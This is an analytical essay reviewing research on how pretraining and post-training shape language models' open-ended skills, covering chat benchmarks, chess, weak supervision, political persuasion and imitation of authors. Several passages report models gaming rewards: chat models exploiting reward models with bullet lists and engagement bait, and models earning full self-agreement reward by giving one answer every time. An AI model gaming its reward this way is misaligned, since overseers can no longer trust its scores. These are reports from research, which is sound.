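DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with only rule-based rewards and no worked examples, scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2. Yin's 4-billion-parameter model scored 29.9 after training on mathematics with a checker. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because different judges graded the two models and R1-Zero tended to mix languages. Still, a base model more than a hundred times larger doesn't seem to have raised the level at which this kind of training stops helping.

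The covariance result suggests why training on algebra would teach a model to answer in chat form. An answer that rambles until it hits the length limit never states a result, so a reward for right answers also favours answers that get to the point and stop. The base model doesn't have to learn this style from scratch. DeepSeek noticed that some web pages in its pretraining text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so that text probably included a lot of chatbot prose.

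One could fairly call this transfer, and a user who switched from the base model to the trained one would notice an enormous improvement. But it doesn't help much with the question of judgment, because a model learns to answer properly only once, and any model people use has already learned it.

### Mathematics before chat, and after

Yin and colleagues tested whether training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a checker, before chat training with the reward model, improved its answers to open-ended requests. The model trained this way scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard, against 79.4 for chat training alone. On AlpacaEval 2 it scored 48.8, against 61.2. The mathematics training made little difference on the first benchmark and seems to have lowered the score on the second.

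In the reverse order, mathematics practice after chat training left Arena-Hard at 80.2 but lowered AlpacaEval 2 from 61.2 to 52.2. Practice on the general questions lowered AlpacaEval 2 only to 60.4. Yin and colleagues repeated only one of their configurations with a different random seed, and the two runs differed by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. Losses of 9 or 12 points are therefore probably real, though they are based on single runs.

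The combination did improve mathematics. The copy trained on mathematics first and chat second solved 83.2% of the MATH500 problems, the best result among the 4-billion-parameter copies. A developer who wants both skills can train for both with little downside, but these results give no evidence that training with checkable rewards prepares a model for chat.

### Other subjects with answer keys

The transfer claim would look stronger still if training with a checker did not improve answers even in other checkable subjects. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Breaking Barriers* on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medical, legal and financial questions and checking claims against tables.

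The observational half of the study compares 18 released models with the models their developers started from. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points on benchmarks from the subjects they had practised and lost 3.2 on other subjects. The spread around these averages is wide, from a gain of 30 points to a loss of 26 even within the practised subjects. Some of it again comes from models learning to answer at all. One model with 14 billion parameters rose from 5% to 82% on a set of simple programming problems, and from 4% to 65% on checking claims against tables. These gains are too large to come from better reasoning after a little extra practice, and the starting model was almost certainly failing to answer properly. The medians are less sensitive to such cases and have the same signs as the averages, with a gain of about 1.7 points in practised subjects and a loss of about 2.5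 elsewhere. Outside the subjects they had practised, 12 of the 18 models got worse.

Released models differ in many other ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained their own. They trained three copies of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from a different area (mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive subjects), with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. No copy improved significantly outside its own area. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, although it did slightly better at programming. Its largest fall was in finance, from 52.0% to 44.7%, while its legal score barely changed.

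The result was a little different when Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Yin and colleagues also used. The model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points in other subjects, and both gains were statistically significant. Hu and colleagues treat this as the same pattern because the gap between practised and unpractised subjects was again about 5 points. But the small gain in unpractised subjects also fits a weaker version of the transfer claim, in which practice carries over a little.

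Reward rose by 71% while one copy was trained on knowledge-intensive questions. After training, that copy did worse than the model without this training on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks, but better in mathematics. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematical problems share a method that a model can learn, whereas legal, medical and financial questions do not.

All of these benchmarks have answer keys, which limits what the study can show about judgment, because answering a legal question with one correct answer is more like taking an exam than giving advice. Many of the questions also depend on facts, and a checker can't supply a fact about a drug that the model never learned. So a model's failure to improve on medical questions may only reflect gaps in its knowledge. Advice about a quarrel with a brother requires few specialised facts, so better reasoning could in principle help more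 there than in medicine.

### Reasoning about everyday requests

Yin and colleagues trained models that answered without a long chain of thought, so their results can't test Jan Leike's guess that reasoning doesn't help with fuzzy tasks. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, directly trained models to reason about everyday requests. Each model wrote a plan and then a response, and a reward model scored only the response. The prompts were about 7,500 requests that people had sent to a chatbot. For each reasoning model, the researchers trained a second model in the same way, except that it answered immediately.

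Reasoning models generally scored higher on chat than their non-reasoning twins across two model families and three training algorithms. When both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reasoning model scored 58.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and its twin scored 45.6. On WildBench, where a judge model uses a checklist for each request and scores run from −100 to 100, the reasoning model scored 50.4 and its twin 42.0. Results for creative writing were more mixed, with reasoning changing the score by −3.3 to +4.8 points on a 100-point scale in the six main pairs.

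Training against the reward model raised the score more than reasoning did. The twin scored 12.1 on WildBench before reinforcement learning and 42.0 after it, and reasoning added another 8.4 points. Leike's guess was about hard tasks and much stronger models, so these results don't refute it. But they show that a chain of thought can improve responses to ordinary open-ended requests if the model has been trained to reason about such requests.

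Reasoning learned from mathematics was much less useful. Bhaskar and colleagues tested several models that other groups had trained on mathematical reasoning, and most were poor at chat. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers, scored 23.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while Meta's ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 32.1.

SimpleRL-Zoo is the most informative of these models because its developers trained it from a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, using reinforcement learning on mathematics. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the same base model in other ways, so their results allow a rough comparison with a copy that learned from worked examples alone. Yin and colleagues had tried to include a similar copy, trained on 5,000 example conversations, but it scored only 12.6 on Arena-Hard and lost a third of its mathematical accuracy. That training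 seems to have damaged the model, so the result is weak evidence about what good examples can do.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −65.8 | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| About 6,000 worked examples of chat | −0.9 | 28.8 | 61.9 |
| Reward model on everyday requests | 13.4 | 48.4 | 50.7 |
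| Reward model on everyday requests, with reasoning | 22.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

Training on mathematics again produced a very large improvement, and in creative writing it did about as well as training the base model with a reward model. But training on only 6,000 worked examples also produced a very large improvement, coming close to the mathematics training on the chat benchmarks and beating it by almost 9 points in creative writing. So very different kinds of training bring a base model to a similar level, as one would expect if most of the early gain comes from learning to answer properly.

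This comparison isn't a clean control either. The examples came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger Google model, and could have taught good habits as well as orderly ones. SimpleRL-Zoo also used different settings and a different amount of training. Still, the comparison makes it hard to read the 14-point gain in creative writing as evidence that training on mathematics improves a model's literary judgment.

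### What the chat benchmarks measure

All of these results about chat depend on the preferences of judge models. Judges may favour long answers with headings and bullet points, and the reward model could simply be teaching a model to write them. On Arena-Hard, the median answer of Yin's chat-trained copy was 970 tokens long, against 734 for the copy that practised mathematics with a checker. But when Yin and colleagues corrected the scores statistically for length and formatting, the chat-trained copy still led 77.0 to 62.8, a gap of 14.2 points compared with 15.2 before the correction.

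This kind of correction can't remove habits that are harder to count. Bhaskar and colleagues found that models without reasoning hacked the reward with surface features such as bullet lists, while reasoning models used subtler tricks such as engagement bait. A judge model may score a flattering opening or an eager closing question highly for the same reason the reward model did.

A reward model learns from preferences between chat responses, and a judge model also compares such responses. The copy trained with the reward model has therefore been trained on something close to what the benchmarks test, unlike the copy trained with a checker. To the extent that the reward model and the judge share mistaken preferences, the benchmarks exaggerate the reward model's gain, and the checker's true share of that gain is higher than 71% and 45%.

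Using a different judge changed the scores a lot but not the ranking. Yin and colleagues regraded three of their copies with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The chat-trained copy's Arena-Hard score fell from 79.4 to 40.5, and its lead over the copy that practised mathematics with a checker fell from 15.2 points to 7.7. They didn't regrade the base model, so it's unknown what share of the chat-trained copy's gain the mathematics copy would achieve with the new judge.

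Some of the scores are doubtful measures of judgment. The best 8-billion-parameter model that Bhaskar and colleagues trained beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and creative writing, where it scored 84.3 against 77.8. It probably learned what the judges on these tests reward, since training on a few thousand prompts is unlikely to give a small model better literary judgment than one of the leading models of 2024. During the same training, its score on a test of simple explicit instructions, such as avoiding commas, fell from 75.6 to 57.1. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which has trouble telling whether a response has followed such instructions.

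Human judgments give the benchmarks some support. Bhaskar and colleagues had people compare responses to WildBench requests, and their reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B did better than the matching version without reasoning. It also beat Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times its size.

Another problem is that many of the requests require little judgment. Technology and computing made up 24% of Yin's chat prompts, the largest share of any subject. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute their best model's weaker result on a newer version of Arena-Hard to its large proportion of mathematics and coding questions. If the older version has a similar mix, that would explain why mathematics practice recovered 71% of the gain on that version but only 45% on AlpacaEval 2. Part of the apparent transfer to chat would then be transfer to programming, a kind of transfer Hu and colleagues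 also found.

None of the experiments tested whether the models became better at judging answers, so a model trained on mathematics might have become a better critic of essays without anyone noticing.

### The size of the base model

Most of these models are small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the experiments varied post-training much more than pretraining. Yin and colleagues came closest to testing scale when they repeated four of their runs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has twice as many parameters as their first model. Before any further training, the larger model scored 45.6 on Arena-Hard and the smaller one scored 26.5. After chat training with the reward model, the gap narrowed to 85.1 against 79.4, and on AlpacaEval 2 the scores were 63.6 and 61.2.

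Comparing the effects of post-training and model size, with other settings equal, is a rough version of a test that could weaken the source claim. Switching the 4-billion-parameter model from mathematics with a checker to chat with a reward model raised its score by 15 points on Arena-Hard and 31 on AlpacaEval 2. Doubling the model's size while keeping the same post-training raised scores by about 5 points on both benchmarks after mathematics training. After chat training, it raised them by about 6 points on Arena-Hard and 2 on AlpacaEval 2. In this range, the choice of post-training matters far more than model size.

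A defender of the source claim has two good replies. First, doubling the parameters is a small step, since DeepSeek's base model is more than 80 times the size of the larger Qwen model. Second, a base model's score before post-training is a poor measure of what it learned in pretraining. Bhaskar and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 trailed Qwen 2.5 on chat benchmarks before reinforcement learning and overtook it afterwards. They suspect that Qwen's developers had already tuned it more heavily for such benchmarks, while Llama still had abilities that training had not brought out. If they are right, two nearly equal base models can score very differently, and the only fair way to compare them is to give each the best available post-training.

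## Experiments that vary the amount of pretraining

A good test of the source claim needs base models that differ much more than 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models do. Pretraining a full-sized language model dozens of times would cost too much, so researchers have mostly used very small models, often on a single subject. Others have given identical post-training to released base models of very different sizes and measured how well the resulting models persuade people.

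### From chess games to chess puzzles

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) covered a very wide range of pretraining scales by building language models that read and write only chess moves. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of games that people played on Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, for the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special event such as check.

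Shen and colleagues post-trained their models in the usual way for reasoning models, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. For fine-tuning, they had a pretrained model propose several ways each puzzle might continue, then joined these lines of play into a chain of thought that ended with the solution. Reinforcement learning used puzzles that have a single best move at every step. The reward was 1 if the model played the whole solution correctly and 0 otherwise. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters.

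A model's results after reinforcement learning depended closely on its pretraining. The researchers summarised the pattern as

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀),

where R is the share of puzzles that the model solves at the first attempt, L is its pretraining loss, C is the amount of computation spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. So f(L) is the score at the reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The gain depends on the number of parameters N and the number of pretraining tokens T.

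Models with a lower pretraining loss nearly always scored higher. The rank correlation between loss and score had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at the largest, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Loss predicted scores better after a lot of reinforcement learning than before any, so this training made the differences between base models clearer.

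Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. As a hypothetical example, if one model scores 50% and gains 8 points from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, while a less pretrained one scores 40% and gains 5, then after a hundredfold increase they score 66% and 50%. The gap grows from 10 points to 16.

The formula applies only to the period before scores level off. Shen and colleagues could estimate the final level only for their 20-million-parameter models, where it varied with pretraining loss, as we would expect if the source claim is true.

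The best share of computation for reinforcement learning still grew with the total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, it was 5% of a small budget and 32% of a large one. Pretraining took most of the computation in both cases, but adding more of it had diminishing returns.

Shen and colleagues also compared the probability of each legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, the training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also often raised the probability of a wrong move that the model already favoured. So the chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt rose a lot, but the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts barely changed for the larger models. Extra pretraining often raised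 the chance of success within 16 attempts more than the same computation spent on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly helped the model choose among moves that pretraining had made available.

### What carries over from chess

The chess puzzles mainly test calculation, because each has one best move at every step. They don't test the judgment players use when, for example, they decide which of two quiet positions they would rather play. Pretraining may be linked more or less strongly to calculation than to good advice.

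Pretraining loss is also an unusually good measure of skill in chess, because it reflects how well a model predicts moves, and solving a puzzle means choosing moves. A language model's loss is measured on web text of all kinds, from recipes to source code, and condolence letters are a tiny fraction of that text. The loss could fall noticeably without the model's letters improving, so we shouldn't expect a correlation of 0.99 between loss and literary skill.

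Still, the study is useful evidence for the source claim. Even with a perfect checker and plenty of puzzles, reinforcement learning did not make up for weak pretraining. A reward model for advice provides a much worse training signal than a chess solution, so pretraining might matter even more for advice. That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that better pretraining helps a model learn from a bad signal as well as from a good one.

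A checker that scores only the move also can't assess the reasons for it. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) got the strongest chess from a model first fine-tuned to predict the best move directly. But reinforcement learning then led this model to write reasoning that was inconsistent with the move it chose. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves gave comparable play, with reasoning that matched the chosen move. A bad explanation doesn't make a chess move wrong, but it matters when someone asks what a poem means, because the explanation is the answer.

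Shen and colleagues repeated part of their experiment in English, with a 1-billion-parameter model and up to 200 billion tokens of text, most of it mathematical web pages. They took 14 versions of the model with different amounts of pretraining and used reinforcement learning to train each on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Versions with lower pretraining loss again performed better after reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more tokens improved faster. So the pattern isn't limited to chess, though it remains untested in subjects without answer keys.

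### Starting reinforcement learning early

Pretraining might matter only up to a threshold, beyond which further improvement could come from reinforcement learning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, looked for such a threshold by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, 20% of them mathematical text, and saving copies along the way. They then used reinforcement learning to train each copy on mathematics problems with a checker.

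The threshold was low for easy problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. From 10 billion tokens onward, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The result at 4 billion tokens is a best case because the team ran the earliest copies with four random seeds and reported the best run, according to a companion post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026). Some of the other runs did not improve at all, even when their training rewards looked almost identical to those of a successful run.

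On competition problems, reinforcement learning raised scores by 5 to 10 points but never caught up with supervised fine-tuning. To close the gap, Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model with four times as many parameters on the same text, and another of the original size with an extra 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning. The larger model scored higher before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain was no larger. The extra text made the gain much larger, and reinforcement learning then matched supervised fine-tuning.

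This fits the chess results fairly well. The speed of improvement in chess also depended more on the number of pretraining tokens than on the number of parameters. The tokens in both studies were closely related to the test, so neither can show whether as much unrelated text would have helped.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the models on six general benchmarks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning left those scores essentially unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. This mildly supports the transfer claim, since practice with a checker did not improve the other skills, but none of the six tests required writing anything like an essay.

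### The amount of text and its subject

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with up to 4 billion parameters, each with a complete pretraining run. Developers usually shrink the parameter adjustments towards the end of pretraining, and a copy saved halfway misses this stage. Qi and colleagues compared a model that had a complete run on 40 billion tokens with a copy saved at 40 billion tokens during a longer run. After the same fine-tuning, the model with the complete run solved 18.0% of the easiest competition problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the saved copy solved 9.4%.

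Bansal and colleagues' early copies probably had the same problem, so their results may understate what a small amount of pretraining can support. Shen and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in their English experiment by ending each copy's training with a short period of smaller adjustments.

For a model of fixed size, more pretraining text soon stopped helping much. A 1-billion-parameter model averaged about 46% on tests of common sense and elementary science after 20 billion tokens of educational web text, and 52% after 80 billion. Another 80 billion tokens added less than a percentage point. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the model's mathematics scores, but those scores also leveled off at about the same amount of pretraining. Qi and colleagues estimate that returns diminish at roughly 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

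Larger models did better only when they were pretrained on enough text. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the most common of 16 answers was right, after identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics. Before post-training, each model was trained on another 50 billion tokens, 42 billion of them mathematical. The other subjects are reasoning about code, logic, tables and everyday facts.

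| General pretraining text | Parameters | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion tokens | 1 billion | 21.4 | 31.0 |
| 80 billion tokens | 4 billion | 20.0 | 29.6 |
| 160 billion tokens | 1 billion | 22.5 | 31.6 |
| 160 billion tokens | 4 billion | 34.8 | 33.2 |

With 160 billion tokens, the larger model was 12.3 points better at mathematics and only 1.6 points better at everything else. Qi and colleagues describe this as a clear improvement in both, which seems generous for a 1.6-point gain. The larger model seems mainly to have learned more from the mathematical text and the mathematical post-training.

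The subject of the text mattered a great deal. A 1-billion-parameter model with 160 billion tokens of general pretraining and some fine-tuning solved 6.0% of school word problems. Adding the further 50 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning raised this to 21.0%. Without any mathematical text, reinforcement learning sometimes left the model worse at mathematics than fine-tuning alone did.

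"Pretraining at scale" therefore covers several things that can vary separately, including the size of the model, the amount of text and how much of the text is relevant to the task. If writing works like mathematics, a developer might improve a model's advice by adding more good advice to the pretraining text, without making the model larger, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Learning from unreliable rewards

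Any reward for open-ended work will sometimes be wrong, so it matters whether better pretraining helps a model learn from a flawed reward. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested this on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They gave models very few problems, an answer key with deliberate errors, or no answer key.

The researchers first compared Qwen models with Llama models, as a rough stand-in for stronger and weaker pretraining in mathematics. One of the Qwen models had an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text in its pretraining. The Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science even when the researchers replaced 70% of the right answers with wrong ones. The Llama models got worse once half of the answers were wrong. In a test with no answer key, the researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with its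 own most common answer. Only the models with the extra mathematical pretraining improved. Others learned to earn full reward by giving the same answer every time, without getting better at the problems.

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides their pretraining text, so Rahman and colleagues also ran a controlled test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model. They trained one copy on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and left a second copy unchanged. They then fine-tuned both copies on 43,500 problems, either with complete reasoning or with the final solutions only, and repeated the three kinds of flawed training.

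With only eight problems, or with the model's own majority answer as the reward, only the copies fine-tuned on complete reasoning improved substantially. The extra 52 billion tokens of pretraining made those improvements much larger, but did little for a copy fine-tuned on only final solutions. When 70% of the answers were wrong, complete reasoning didn't help without the extra pretraining. Rahman and colleagues call the pretraining a multiplier rather than a substitute, which fits their results well.

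This is a problem for a strong version of the claim that judgment comes from pretraining. The examples with complete reasoning came to about a billion tokens, roughly a fiftieth of the extra pretraining, and without them the extra pretraining helped very little in two of the three settings. The results are still consistent with a weaker version, in which pretraining determines how much a model can gain from good post-training.

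These results are harder to apply to a reward model that grades letters. The wrong answers in the experiment were scattered at random over the problems, so correct methods still tended to earn more reward. A judge model's mistakes are more systematic. For example, it may score flattery too highly. Rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer is closer to this case, because a model can exploit that reward in the same way on every problem. Most of the models did, so the strong results with random errors are probably too optimistic a guide to open-ended work.

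### Persuading people

All of these experiments used tasks with answer keys. Political persuasion has no answer key, but researchers can measure it directly by asking people for their opinions after they read a message or talk to a model.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, recruited 25,982 adults in the United States in the spring of 2024. Each person gave an opinion on one of ten policy issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. Some first read a message of about 200 words by one of 24 language models, others read a message by a human, and a control group read nothing. The researchers fine-tuned 22 open base models, from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 general examples, so these models differed mainly in their pretraining. The other two were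 the commercial models GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The effect rose by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameter count (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm), but the gains flattened among the largest models. A model with 7 billion parameters was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus, and no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human ones. The best-fitting curve implied that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than a point more persuasive than one with 300 billion.

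To see why size helped, Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Small models often failed these tests, while the largest always passed. After the researchers adjusted for this score, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Similarly, the early gains of base models on chat benchmarks came largely from learning to answer at all. The analysis was exploratory, though, and the score could also reflect other qualities that improve with size.

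In a second project, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested conversations instead of single messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect, so their answers weren't just polite.

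The researchers again gave identical post-training to a range of open base models, this time measuring scale by the computation used for pretraining. Each tenfold increase in computation made the models 1.83 points more persuasive, with a 95% interval of 1.42 to 2.25. When they pooled these with models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the increase was 1.59 points. For the company models alone it was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, which is too wide to conclude much from.

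They then compared scale with other ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining computation, same post-training | 1.83 |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, company models | 0.63 |
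| Prompting for facts and evidence, against a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the person's opinion. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

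Based on the fitted slope, choosing replies with the reward model increased persuasion about as much as multiplying pretraining computation by 18 would. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o was equivalent to multiplying it by about 80. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which had roughly five times its computation according to outside estimates. At the model sizes companies were already using in 2025, increasing persuasion therefore took far fewer resources through better post-training than through a larger model.

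Pretraining scale matters more across a wider range of model sizes. The largest open model with the common post-training used about 5,000 times as much pretraining computation as the smallest, and the slope implies a difference of 6.8 points between them, much larger than the effect of any change in post-training in the table. It would count against the source claim if two kinds of post-training differed by more than two sizes of model, but whether they do depends on which sizes one compares.

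The reward model also never changed the persuading model's parameters. It only picked the best of the replies that the model could already write, so the 8-billion-parameter model must have been producing some persuasive replies among weaker ones. A defender of the source claim can fairly say that pretraining supplied the skill and the reward model selected it. But in that case a modest amount of pretraining was enough, which fits poorly with the view that better open-ended work requires larger models.

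### Persuasion as a stand-in for judgment

Persuasion has a lot in common with advice and interpretation, because a persuader has to choose among many possible arguments and anticipate what a particular person will think of them. The experiments also measured the effect on tens of thousands of people, which avoids the quirks of judge models.

However, much of the models' success came from making more factual claims. Each additional claim made a conversation about 0.3 points more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion that the experimental conditions could explain. A small model can make many claims when prompted to, but someone who asks how to approach an estranged brother doesn't need a long list of facts.

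The claims weren't always true either. When prompted to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% with other prompts. Choosing replies with the reward model made the open models more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Accuracy matters more in an adviser than persuasiveness does, and among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were reliably more accurate. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations improved accuracy by 4.9 points without making the models more persuasive.

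The diminishing returns to size might also reflect the audience. A 200-word message can change people's minds only so much, so the test could miss differences that a good editor would notice at once. In conversation, at least, the limit isn't close. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and post-training would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later compared AI with people who included elite debaters, four of them world champions.

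The most important difference is that persuasion produces a result within minutes. The reward model could learn from tens of thousands of measured changes of opinion, which makes persuasion closer to a checkable task than it first appears. Training a reward for advice in the same way would require asking tens of thousands of people, weeks later, whether the advice had worked. An interpretation of a poem has no such outcome to measure, so a reward for it would have to rely on readers' opinions. Results from persuasion therefore probably overstate what a learned reward can do for advice, and overstate it more for interpretation.

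## Training models to write by imitation and by learned rewards

Nobody can measure the quality of a short story the way Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion. A developer can train a model to write better stories by having it imitate good ones, or by turning readers' preferences into a reward and training the model on that. Researchers have tried both methods more thoroughly on creative writing than on any other open-ended task. Either method might teach a model something new or only bring out what it learned in pretraining.

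### Imitating one author at a time

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes and three chatbots, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. Writers and models received the same 20 excerpts by the author, description of the author's style and detailed account of what should happen in the passage. The writers earned $75 for each passage and could take as long as they liked.

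The researchers then fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train each copy to produce the passages from their descriptions. The training set excluded the passages that the human writers had to emulate.

Readers saw one human and one AI passage without labels and chose the better written one or, in a separate task, the one closer in style to a real passage by the author. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates recruited online. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

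The study reports odds ratios, which make readers' preferences look stronger than they are. Each ratio is the odds that readers chose the AI passage divided by the odds that they chose the human one. With only two choices, those odds are reciprocals, so the ratio is the square of the odds for the AI passage. An AI that wins 74% of comparisons has odds of 2.85 to 1 and an odds ratio of about 8. The table gives both figures.

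| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: AI chosen | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| MFA writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The trained writers clearly preferred human prose to that of the prompted chatbots. After fine-tuning, they preferred the models' prose, strongly for style but only modestly for quality (95% interval about 52% to 63%). General readers already leaned towards the prompted models' prose, and fine-tuning strengthened that preference.

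The writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. Fleiss' kappa for the quality of the fine-tuned passages was 0.67 among the writers and 0.12 among the general readers, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The writers' 58% therefore reflects clear wins for the AI passage in some pairs and clear losses in others, rather than indifference. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal among expert judges, and in interviews afterwards the writers described losing confidence in their own taste.

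The two halves of the study are not fully comparable. The prompted half covers 50 authors and three models, while the fine-tuned half covers 30 AI passages from one model, each paired with three human ones. Among the 30 authors who appear in both halves, readers' preference for the AI passages on quality was higher in the fine-tuned half for 24, with a median gain of 13.4 percentage points. That figure pools general readers and writers, and general readers outnumbered writers seven to one on each pair.

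An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The writers had disliked the prompted passages partly because they were dense with clichés. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between looking machine-made and losing a comparison before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterward.

Fine-tuning took little text. It cost between $22 and $273 per author at $25 per million tokens, which implies roughly 1 to 11 million tokens, with a median of about 3 million. Olmo 3's pretraining text was more than a million times as long. Copies trained on more of an author's text did no better, though more text should have helped if they had been learning each style from nothing. It seems more likely that GPT-4o could already write in something close to these styles, and that a little imitation displaced the polite, predictable voice that people complain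 about in chatbot prose.

This result is roughly what we would expect if a base model is a mixture of writers, and it is consistent with the source claim. But the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o, the one model of the three whose developer offered fine-tuning at the time. Repeating the experiment on a much smaller model would show how much the result depends on pretraining scale.

The task also left out much of a writer's judgment. The instructions specified what should happen in the passage, so the writers and models chose the words, rhythm and point of view but not the subject or plot. At 450 words, the passages were too short to test whether a story holds together.

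### How post-training narrows a model's writing

If a few million tokens can change a chatbot's prose this much, its earlier post-training may have hidden some of its skill. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base models with post-trained versions on tasks that call for unpredictable output. Post-trained models favoured 7 when asked for a random number and became almost fully predictable in some states of games such as rock-paper-scissors. Their creative writing was pleasant at the expense of originality. Models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

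Several studies in 2026 tried to find which training stage was responsible. The open Olmo models suit this work because their developers release a copy after each stage. Many developers now include a stage of direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely, without a separate reward model.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured how surprising each new response to a prompt is, given the earlier ones. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, this measure fell after supervised fine-tuning, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning with a checker. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly found that post-training narrowed the range of themes, emotions and styles in fiction.

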